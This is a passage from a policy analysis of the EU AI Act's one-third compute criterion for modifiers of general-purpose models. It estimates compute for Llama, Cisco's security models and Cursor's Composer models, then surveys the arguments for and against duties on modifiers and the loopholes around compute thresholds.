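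The chip-hour column uses the training times from the model card (1.46 million, 7 million and 30.84 million GPU hours). It also uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the values in the European Commission's example for the same type of chip. For the 8B model, the result is 3.6 times the token estimate, far outside the 30% margin. For the 70B model, it is twice the token estimate, which puts the model over the 10²⁵ threshold and makes it look like a systemic-risk model.

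The assumed utilisation causes most of the difference. The two methods would agree if the chips had run at about 14% of peak speed for the 8B model, 25% for the 70B model and 33% for the 405B model. Those values are close to the 15–35% that the research institute Epoch AI assumes for pretraining in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Commission's 50% therefore looks too high. Its chip-based estimate for a language model with 1 billion parameters is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, that would imply about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the Commission's list.

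The choice of method could matter to a modifier near the one-third threshold. A modifier that estimated the original model's compute from chip hours at 50% utilisation and its own from tokens could train Llama 3.1 8B on 18 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold, instead of 5 trillion. This 3.6-fold difference would not bring ordinary fine-tuning up to the threshold.

### Where published specialists fall

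Kassianik and colleagues had 5.1 billion tokens of security text for Foundation-Sec-8B after filtering and held back 1% for testing. One pass over the rest takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the worked example above. Cisco would have needed about a thousand passes, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach one-third. Filtering less strictly would not have closed the gap, because all the raw web material it collected would have come to less than a trillion tokens at the same number of bytes per token.

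For other specialist models, the number of training examples gives a rough estimate of compute. Cisco's later reasoning model was trained on about two million generated examples. At 5,000 tokens each, a generous guess, they would add 10 billion tokens to the 5 billion from the first stage. TxGemma was trained on about 7 million short examples. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 27B version, or 2% of the fallback threshold that could apply to an outside modifier.

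Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the exception. It built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson says the base model accounts for only about a quarter of the total compute. For the successor, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the company's own share as 85%.

| Specialist | Original model | Further training | Compute relative to the one-third line | Source |
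|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 billion tokens, one pass | 0.1% | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | The same, plus about 2 million examples | About 0.3%, without reinforcement learning | Yang and colleagues |
| TxGemma-27B | Gemma 2 27B | About 7 million examples | About 2% of the fallback line per pass | Wang and colleagues |
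| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Three times the original's compute | 900% | eWeek |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 times the original's compute | 1,700% | Cursor |

The percentages are calculated from the makers' figures, and those for the reasoning model and TxGemma also depend on the assumed length of an example. There is a wide gap between the conventional specialists and Cursor's models. A modifier using ten times as much compute as Cisco would still be below the one-third line, and one using a tenth of what Cursor's figures imply would be above it or only just under it.

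### Which compute counts

For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For systemic-risk models, it generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Developers also use this broader count to check whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The difference matters for synthetic data, meaning training text that a model generated. Under the broad count, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100. It may leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. Llama 3.1 8B is not a systemic-risk model, so the narrow count applies, and Cisco can ignore the compute Google's Gemini used to generate examples for the reasoning model. If Cisco had started from a systemic-risk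 model, it would have had to estimate that compute, even though Google doesn't publish Gemini's size.

The broad count also includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges or starts from, so a derivative's total includes all the compute the original developer used. This rule concerns the total and leaves open how much of a merger counts as the modification. Merging two models with 8 billion parameters takes some tens of billions of operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. If the second model's training compute counted towards the modification, merging two models trained with equal compute would cross the one-third line, but otherwise no merger ever would. Merged models also share a base, which would be counted twice if their compute were added together. For ordinary models, the more natural reading is that merging adds nothing to the modification's compute, because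 it involves no training.

Distillation creates the largest gap between the compute that a modifier counts and the compute behind the model's skills. The Commission excludes the compute that trained the teacher model, so a modifier can use a teacher that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and count only the updates to its small student. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher with ten times the student's parameters performs 20 operations for every 6 in the student's training. The broad count would probably include the teacher's operations as synthetic data generation, but the narrow count excludes them.

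Developers may also exclude tests of the finished model, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score answers, and calculations that they repeat only to save memory.

The Commission does not say how to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The model generates the text of each attempt, so the attempts resemble private synthetic data and would fall under the broad count. The narrow count requires that generating them "directly" contributes to parameter updates. This is debatable, because the update depends on the attempts but the weights change in a later calculation.

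The effect of leaving generation out of the compute count depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, leaving out generation lowers the count by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 of training, and leaving it out lowers the count by more than three-quarters.

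The guidelines also don't address successive modifications by different parties. Suppose one firm modifies a model using 20% of the original training compute and publishes the result, and a second firm then modifies that version using the same amount. Together they have added 40%, but neither has exceeded one-third alone. If the additions counted together, the second firm would become a provider because of work it didn't do and might not know about. If the second firm instead measured its work against the version it downloaded, it could add more compute before becoming a provider, since that version already includes the first firm's compute. The Commission's wording, which compares "the modification" with "the original model", fits separate counting better. The question matters little for typical fine-tuning, because it would take about a thousand modifications the size of Cisco's to add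 up to a third.

### Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning Kimi, a Chinese model. Within two days, outsiders had found traces of Kimi in it and Cursor had confirmed the connection. A modifier that became a provider under the AI Act would almost certainly have to include such a connection in its documentation.

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks, in which the model edited files, ran commands and was scored on the quality of its solution. Both stages updated the whole model.

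Reports of Robinson's figure differ. eWeek's report and VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* say that a quarter of the total compute came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) says that a quarter of the pretraining compute did. If The Decoder's version is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot for pretraining alone, and more for reinforcement learning. In either version, Cursor used at least nine times the compute set by the one-third threshold.

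Cursor reported these shares itself, and it had a reason to play up its contribution after the criticism. Outsiders can't recalculate them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the data for Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. But Moonshot, which had no obvious reason to overstate Cursor's contribution at its own expense, also described the work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

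It is also unclear whether "compute" here means operations, chip hours or money. This could matter because chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, for which Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20%, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. In the least favourable case, the figure refers to hours on equally fast chips, Moonshot's chips ran at 35% and all of Cursor's ran at 5%. Cursor's compute would then fall from three times the original to 0.43 times, still above one-third. Leaving out the generation of attempts as well would bring it to about 0.32, just below one-third. But that case ignores Cursor's continued pretraining, which would have run at a higher utilisation. Composer 2 very probably exceeded one-third, and Composer 2.5, with nearly twice the ratio, is even more likely to have done so.

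Composer 2 may have crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*, a catalogue page for the model, gives about 15 trillion tokens for the continued pretraining that turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that is 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Kimi K2's own pretraining was about as long, the total for the base is about 5.8 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. Composer 2, at four times the base, would then have taken between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor would face the safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The estimate assumes that Cursor's shares are shares of operations, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

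The argument that Composer 2 is too narrow to be a general-purpose model looks weak, because the Commission counts code as text and the model also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Cursor might still make that argument and point to co-founder Aman Sanger's statement, reported by The Decoder, that the model would not help with taxes or write poems.

The extra training changed the model a great deal. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test of real programming tasks, and Composer 2 scores 61.3. The report also gives results on two public tests. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.5.

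Cursor also found that the model's prediction error on its internal code fell "log-linearly" during continued pretraining, which normally means that each tenfold increase in training produces roughly the same improvement. If so, going from 0.03% to 0.3% of the original compute would help about as much as going from 30% to 300%, with no jump at one-third. The pattern comes from one company's run on one kind of text, but it fits the gains Cisco made with a tiny share of Llama's compute.

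### Whether more modifiers will cross

The Commission expects more modifiers to pass the one-third threshold as they use more compute, though in July 2025 it gave no example of one that had. Cursor has since passed it twice, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), with its share of the compute growing from about 75% for Composer 2 to 85% for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for others to reach one-third. Continued pretraining needs text, and few fields have trillions of tokens of it. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so a firm can keep using compute for as long as it has tasks and a way to check the results. Software suits this unusually well because a program can run the code and test it. Drug discovery and medicine have fewer tasks that a computer can check in seconds.

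Firms no longer have to build all the infrastructure for large modifications themselves. Fireworks AI used its own platform to generate the attempts for Cursor's reinforcement learning. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe Applied Compute's service for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3, which has almost 3 trillion parameters, and a coding agent they trained to test the service. Their vendor announcement shows that large modifications have become easier, but not that any customer has come near one-third.

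Firms have many models to start from. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP in July 2025, and another 126 possibly above it, though not all of these are open. VentureBeat argues that every company building specialised products on open models faces the same choice as Cursor, because the most capable open models with permissive licences come mostly from Chinese laboratories. That explains why firms would start from a model like Kimi, but it doesn't mean they would spend three times as much compute on it as its developer did.

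The one-third threshold also rises as developers pretrain on more tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have crossed the threshold at 600 billion. For Llama 3.1 it takes 5 trillion, and for two small models in the European Commission's annex, which trained on 36 trillion tokens each, it takes 12 trillion. A hospital or security firm with a fixed collection of documents therefore falls further below the threshold with each generation of open models. A modifier gets closer only if its compute grows faster than the original developers'.

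The amount of compute that developers use for post-training gives mixed evidence about what modifiers will do. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training productively, and would probably use more training compute again once it had. If the large laboratories learn to improve models with much more reinforcement learning, modifiers can copy them, but the original models will also be trained with more compute.

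The threshold for systemic-risk models may change too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Raising the threshold would raise the fallback line for modifiers of systemic-risk models, but it would not change the one-third criterion where the original model's compute is known.

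On this evidence, the Commission's forecast is right about a few well-funded firms that do heavy reinforcement learning, mainly on code, and wrong about the typical fine-tuner. Even those firms may not remain modifiers for long. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, which would make it an original developer of that model.

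## The case for leaving most modifiers outside the rules

The one-third criterion leaves nearly everyone who fine-tunes an open model without duties as a provider. Many people who build and study these models support that result, whatever they think of the arithmetic behind it. They argue that most modifiers adapt models to harmless jobs, such as sorting email or summarising medical notes, and that many have only a handful of staff. The AI Act's duties for model providers suit laboratories that employ lawyers and safety testers. If hospitals, universities and start-ups had to meet the same duties, many would give up the work, and the authorities would receive a mass of documents about harmless models. On this view, legal responsibility should fall on the original developer or on the person who puts a model to harmful use.

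### Many modifiers, most of them harmless

Nobody has an exact count of modifiers, but Williams and colleagues put the number in the thousands. They also cite a reported figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and many of these seem to be modified versions of other models. If only 1% of the 900,000 brought provider duties, the AI Office would have 9,000 models to supervise, about 45 times the 201 that Epoch AI had counted above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model in July 2025.

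Modifiers range from individuals and academics to multinational companies. They do work that the original developers lack the staff and expertise to do, and some of it makes the world safer, as when a security firm adapts a model to defend networks.

All these people may have duties because of one late addition to the Act. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain* that negotiators inserted the sentence on fine-tuning in recital 109 during the final technical meetings, after the political agreement. Until then, European companies had heard that the chapter would apply only to firms like OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Bertuzzi thought the AI Office was unlikely to have the capacity to monitor so many fine-tuners. He expected it to concentrate on the largest providers and look further down the chain only when something went wrong or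 to check samples.

Open-source developers had raised the same worry while the Act was still under negotiation. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that the proposed duties might be feasible for a corporation with a compliance department but not for "everyday developers and independent researchers". In EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AI Act*, published in 2023, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups asked lawmakers to clarify that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring duties under the Act. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made a similar plea for small community projects in *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, but said it wanted no exemption for its own commercial work.

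Lawmakers met these requests only in part, by exempting some open-source models from part of the paperwork.

If every modifier were a provider, a hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its discharge letters and supplied the result to a neighbouring hospital for a fee would have to document the training, write a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Data-protection law already governs its use of the letters. The hospital might have the same duties even if it used the model only in-house, because Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model only when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises patients' records would probably fail both conditions.

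### A test that small firms can apply

The Commission accepted much of this reasoning from the start. The European Commission (2025) opens its final guidelines with the Act's two aims, promoting innovation and uptake of AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), gave the policy reasons in more detail. The Commission wrote there that only modifications with a significant bearing on the reasons for having the duties should make someone a provider.

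It also wanted a criterion that was easy to check, because many organisations would have to work out whether they were providers. It judged tests of a model's abilities still too immature for classifying models. It considered training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the best available measure for legal certainty, and promised to keep looking for alternatives that smaller organisations could use fairly easily.

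The hospital can tell whether a compute rule applies by multiplying two numbers, whereas a rule based on danger would require it to find out first whether its letter-writing model had become dangerous. But a measure that is easy to check can be a poor guide to what the law is meant to address, as the Commission conceded about compute.

European policy has since moved further towards supporting open models. According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the European Technological Sovereignty Package and its Open Source Strategy have changed the question from whether Europe should support open-source AI to how it can build the necessary structures and capabilities. Heavy duties on people who adapt open models would fit poorly with that policy, although policymakers can support open source and still care about what the modified models can do.

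### Replies to the April draft

Businesses objected that the draft's fixed thresholds, which were far lower than the ones the Commission eventually adopted, could catch ordinary work. AFME, an association of banks, brokers and other participants in Europe's financial markets, described fine-tuning in its *Consultation Response* (2025) as "a business-as-usual Deployer activity". Under the Act, a deployer uses an AI system in its work and has much lighter duties than a provider. AFME wanted the Commission to exclude models that perform narrow tasks in one domain, even if a bank had built them on a much larger general model.

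BSA (2025), which represents large software companies, called the compute threshold arbitrary. Its policy director for the region, Hadrien Valembois, argued that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not take on the duties of one that develops a large model for the public. The AI Office had said that the threshold would need updates, and BSA worried that repeated changes would make it hard for small firms to plan.

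The App Association, a trade group for small software firms, told the AI Office in its *Comments of ACT* (2025) that its members were quite likely to be modifiers. It could not see how to limit a modifier's duties to the modification, because there is no standard way to separate the effects of a modification from the behaviour of the underlying model. A small firm may also lack the original training data, so it may be unable to tell whether it caused a given behaviour. This is a fair objection to safety duties, but a weaker one to a duty to summarise new training data, which the modifier collected itself.

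*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticizes the draft rule on total compute. It warns that a small firm might cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models by making a trivial change to a model just below it, and that firms might skip minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. It also points out that modifiers often cannot learn the original model's compute, because developers have to disclose it only to the authorities.

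The draft rule could have caught trivial changes, but only rarely. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the rule would have covered that work only if the original model had come within about 0.02% of the threshold. A minimum size for modifications would have solved this problem, but the Commission dropped the whole rule instead.

FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit research institute that supplies scientific information, disagreed with much of this. Its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) rejects compute as the measure for both models and modifications. It compares this measure to judging a plastic product by how long the manufacturer heated the plastic rather than by whether it has a sharp edge. The institute did not accept that ability tests are too immature, since developers rely on them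 to advertise their models. It also argued that developers have little reason to score low on purpose, because a low score makes a model look weak. That reasoning works for general ability but fails for dangerous skills, which few firms advertise and which a firm could gain by understating.

| Respondent | Compute as the measure of a modification | What it proposed instead or in addition |
|---|---|---|
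| AFME | Accepted | A modifier becomes a provider only if the model can handle many more tasks or new kinds of input |
| BSA | Rejected | A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly increases the capabilities and risks that the Act is about |
| *Key concerns* | Accepted for now | An optional comparison of abilities before and after |
| FIZ Karlsruhe | Rejected | For models in general, a judgement of risk in use, or scores on standard tests |

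The proposals differ widely in how they would treat a dangerous specialist model. AFME's test measures breadth, so a model that became far better at breaking into computers, and at nothing else, would not make its modifier a provider. The anonymous *Key concerns* has a similar weakness. It would exempt modifiers whose model did no better than the original in a majority of broad categories, such as reasoning, science, handling long texts and software engineering. A model that improved only at software engineering and at acting autonomously would therefore be exempt. BSA, an industry group that wanted fewer duties, proposed a test based on risk. That test would cover a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous, so it could reach some modifiers whom the one-third criterion misses.

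In Question 10 of its consultation, the Commission asked respondents for examples of modifications to systemic-risk models that stay below the compute threshold but significantly change the risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. AFME did not answer. FIZ Karlsruhe named fine-tuning for specific tasks such as disinformation, but offered no measurements.

### The argument of Williams, Schuett and Anderljung

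Williams and colleagues make the most careful case for leaving most modifiers outside the rules, without claiming that modifiers are harmless. A modifier can raise risk by making a model more capable or by weakening the safeguards the original developer built in. Either can happen by accident, since an improvement with a legitimate purpose may also help someone cause harm.

A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from each improvement technique as the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques matched the effect of more than five times the original compute, and many matched more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures also cover other techniques, such as giving a model tools and better instructions, and they concern general benchmarks rather than dangerous skills.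 They still suggest that the compute spent on a modification is a weak guide to its effect.

Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of harm from modified models surprisingly scarce. They point to modified versions of Stable Diffusion that produce more realistic deepfakes, but cannot show that any particular deepfake came from one. The scarcity may mean that modified models do little harm, or that nobody can trace the harm to a modification.

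Regulating modifiers directly would let authorities act against someone who had made a model dangerous, and well-meaning firms would know what the law required. Even with only a light duty to register, regulators would know who the modifiers are. But the burden would fall most heavily on small firms. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they lacked the money to comply or thought inspection unlikely. Safety work might also get worse if thousands of inexperienced firms had to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its use.

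Williams and colleagues add that a modifier may know too little about the original model to find or fix a problem. This argument is strongest for customers who fine-tune a hosted model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a modifier with the weights may be in a better position to assess its own changes. Such a modifier can test the finished model as thoroughly as its budget allows, even if it knows little about the original training.

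They would therefore put the main duty on original developers, who are fewer and richer. A developer assessing a model's risks would have to consider how others might modify it, identify changes that would make the risk unacceptable, and add safeguards where feasible. It could test some of those changes itself and leave a safety margin in its assessment. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could also screen and monitor its customers.

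This approach has drawbacks too. An original developer might find it simplest to forbid modification, or to keep detailed records of its customers' activity. It might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules barred the parent company from doing. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the measures are impractical for open models, whose developers can't screen or monitor people who already have a copy. Whether safeguards built into the weights can replace these measures is a technical question.

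EU law implements this proposal only for systemic-risk models, so neither Meta nor Cisco has to test Llama 3.1 8B, or the security model Cisco made from it, for dangerous skills. Williams and colleagues would leave that gap open. They would consider duties only for people who modify a model that is already regulated, because they think such duties should support the existing rules rather than extend them to new models. They accept that, in theory, a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks after a modifier had greatly improved it.

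### Guidance for modifiers

The least intrusive measure Williams and colleagues recommend is voluntary guidance for modifiers and original developers. Modifiers would choose models whose developers supply documentation and accept incident reports, and would avoid changes likely to raise risk. If they suspected that a change had raised risk, they would assess the model before releasing it. Original developers would explain which changes are risky, label versions clearly and recommend tests for modified models.

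A small firm could use such guidance to press a large developer for information it needs. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on a draft of the Code of Practice for model providers, lists weaker transparency requirements among the changes that should worry smaller actors. Open-source developers who want few duties for themselves may still want their suppliers to have more.

Guidance also lets a government try out a requirement before making it compulsory, and it needs no new legislation. But modifiers can ignore it. Many have few resources, and someone who wants a dangerous model has no reason to follow it.

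### Lessons from drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Companies in other industries also alter other companies' products. Williams and colleagues describe how a generic drug maker must show regulators that its version is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, before selling it. In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug after notifying regulators, but needs approval before making major ones.

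Aviation works similarly. A firm that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

In the chemical and food industries, suppliers bear more of the responsibility. EU rules on explosives precursors require suppliers to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. American makers of food additives must state how to use them safely. Under EU food law, each business must be able to name the companies it bought from and sold to, so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient.

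These comparisons only partly support the case for leaving modifiers alone. Drug and aviation regulators place duties on the firm that makes the change. They spare minor changes, but they define "minor" by the likely effect on safety, not by how much work went into the change. The chemical model fits hosted services, where the supplier knows its customers, but it fits open weights badly because one download can produce any number of copies. Traceability transfers more easily because a modifier could, at very little cost, record which model it started from and what it changed.

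### When modifiers should face duties after all

Williams and colleagues set two conditions for regulating a modifier. First, the modification must have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Second, duties on the modifier must meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what duties on the original developer achieve. They also sketch criteria for identifying such cases, including the deliberate weakening of safeguards. A modifier who met these criteria would have to register with an authority and show either that the change had not made the risk unacceptable or that effective measures were in place against it.

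Before regulating modifiers, policymakers should investigate harms involving AI models and find out whether modified versions caused them. If modified versions caused enough harm despite guidance and rules for original developers, the case for regulating modifiers would be stronger.

Williams and colleagues themselves suggest, however, that harms are hard to trace to modifications. A government that waits for traced harm without first requiring records may wait indefinitely. Registration or a duty to keep records would have to come before the decision it is meant to inform.

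### Regulating harmful use instead

Some opponents of modifier duties would regulate how people use a model rather than shift those duties to the original developer. Stability AI asked lawmakers to base duties on a model's actual or intended use, as the Act does for AI systems. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, suggested to Bertuzzi that the Act might already work roughly this way. On one possible interpretation, fine-tuning significantly changes a firm's duties only if it gives the resulting application a purpose that puts people's health or fundamental rights at risk.

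This position usually comes with a test of what researchers call marginal risk, which is how much more harm people can do with a model than without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the test prominent in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which compared open models with hosted ones and with older tools such as web search. If a search engine gives the same help, restricting the model achieves little. The App Association restated the test in 2025, when it asked the AI Office to base risk analysis on demonstrable evidence that a model increases systemic risk "beyond existing alternatives". It regarded many of the risks in the draft Code as speculative and argued that its members could not tell which threats were pressing.

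Under this test, an alarming answer from a chatbot does not automatically count as a new danger. The test does not by itself show that modifiers should be free of duties, and Williams and colleagues list the 2024 paper among works suggesting that modification may call for additional measures. The result depends heavily on the baseline, since a fine-tuned model may add a great deal of skill compared with its original but none compared with the best open model available. The second baseline also rises with every release, so a series of models could each add a negligible amount of risk while the total grew substantially. A hosted model with the same skill is not an equal alternative if its provider blocks dangerous requests.

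This approach relies on criminal law for people who cause harm deliberately, and that law can apply before there is a victim. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence would target one kind of modified model without imposing duties on anyone else who fine-tunes a model. It works because such a model has no legitimate use. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so lawmakers could not ban it in the same way.

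Liability law covers careless as well as malicious modifiers. Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. Williams and colleagues think this duty may suit modifiers particularly well, because someone who adapts a model to a single field can more easily foresee what might go wrong there. Courts can apply the duty to risks that no legislator anticipated. Firms pay only for harm that occurs, so the maker of an email filter that injures nobody owes nothing. Official guidance could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Legislators could also help victims by having courts presume that the developer was responsible unless it shows otherwise.

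The same authors doubt that tort law is enough. A victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Courts develop the law slowly. Contracts can also shift the cost, for instance when the modifier agrees to cover the original developer's losses.

Free models create another problem. FIZ Karlsruhe notes that under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, supplying a product without monetising it at all should not in principle count as commercial activity. The institute wanted the AI Act read the same way, so that compliance costs fall on businesses that can include them in their prices. This would protect a university that shares a model for research, but also an anonymous volunteer who gives away a dangerous one, leaving victims to prove fault against a person they might never identify. Even a known modifier may be unable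 to pay. A start-up with two employees could not compensate the victims of a serious biological or cyber incident.

### What the argument depends on

The burden on small modifiers is a good reason to spare them duties that bring little benefit, but it would not be if their work often produced serious danger. The argument therefore holds only if at least one of two claims is true. The first is that cheap fine-tuning adds little dangerous skill to what a model, or the tools around it, already offers. The second is that original developers can prevent dangerous derivatives before they publish the weights.

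AFME calls fine-tuning routine work, which assumes that it adds little. Williams and colleagues rely more on original developers, but acknowledge that the available measures may not work for open models. The AI Act does not require original developers to try those measures for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. For most open models that small firms adapt, the case for exempting modifiers therefore depends on how much dangerous capability a small amount of extra training can add.

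## The case for a trigger based on dangerous skill

The case for sparing modifiers is that they typically adapt models to harmless work, but critics of the one-third criterion are concerned with the rare exception. If one fine-tuned model among tens of thousands gives its users real help in attacking computer networks or making a pathogen, they argue, a safety law should single out that model, and a count of arithmetic operations can't do that. They would tie a modifier's duties to what the modified model can do. In its strongest form, the proposal uses a dangerous skill as the trigger, meaning an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry or cyberattack.

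### What a count of operations leaves out

Training a model on 5 billion tokens takes the same number of operations whether the text consists of recipes or of instructions for breaking into networks. Neither modification meets the one-third criterion, but Cursor's does, because it used at least nine times the threshold to make a coding assistant. A compute rule therefore covers a large modification with an ordinary commercial purpose and excludes every small one, whatever its subject.

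The Commission put the threshold where it expected a modification to change a model significantly, which is a reason to place duties on modifiers above it. Exempting those below it is justified only if smaller modifications do not change a model significantly, and the Commission offered no evidence for that. Cisco's security model is evidence against it, since it gained nine points on a test of classifying software flaws with about 0.03% of the original compute. Classifying flaws is not a dangerous skill, but the fine-tuning would have used the same amount of compute if it were.

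Supporters of this trigger can also answer the argument about burdens. A hospital that trains a model on discharge letters gives it no dangerous skill, so it would have no extra duties however much compute it used. In principle, the trigger would be lighter than a compute rule for harmless modifiers and stricter for dangerous ones. However, someone would have to determine which modifiers are dangerous.

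### Four ways to stay under a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that make a model more capable without taking its training compute past a legal threshold. Written before the Commission published its guidelines, it compares three texts: the AI Act; Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so only the AI Act is in force.

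A developer whose model sits just below a threshold could avoid the duties that come with training a larger one from scratch by fine-tuning the model it has, if nobody adds the two runs together. To separate this disguised retraining from ordinary adaptation, Pistillo and Villalobos first looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable gain in general ability. They used the scaling law from DeepMind's work on its *Chinchilla* model, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of that error vary by about 1%, so they required a fall of 2% to count as a real improvement. Solving 0.98 = (1 + x)⁻⁰·¹⁵ gives x = 0.144, or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. Fine-tuning beyond 15% of the original compute, in one run or several added together, would then count towards the threshold.

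By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the error by about 4%, roughly double the smallest improvement they consider detectable. The choice of threshold matters in the earlier example, where a modifier takes a model past 10²⁵ FLOP by adding 22% of the original compute. The 15% rule would count that addition, but under the Commission's guidelines nobody is responsible for the total.

The table lists all four techniques and the remedies proposed for them. These remedies are for the EU, except the 15% rule for fine-tuning, which Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States because the AI Act already refers to cumulative compute.

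| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy | Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Detectable general gain from about 14.4% more compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | A modifier's compute normally brings no duties up to one-third |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with an older one as teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Regulate the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP | The teacher's training compute does not count |
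| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger model | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious | The compute behind the original weights counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Extra inference compute | Lets the model work longer on each request | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Ordinary use of the model does not count |

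The estimates vary in quality, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. The tenfold figure for reuse is the weakest. For distillation, they infer it partly from student models about a tenth the size of their teachers, but a smaller model needs a tenth of the compute only if it trains on the same amount of text. In the direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Other tenfold figures come from reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. The 76% saving for expansion comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved about 60% on a small text model.

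None of the four remedies would cover a specialist model trained with little compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15% of the original compute corresponds to 2.25 trillion tokens, more than 400 times what Cisco used. Pistillo and Villalobos intend this, arguing that fine-tuning rarely changes general abilities and that regulators could not track all of it, since Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024.

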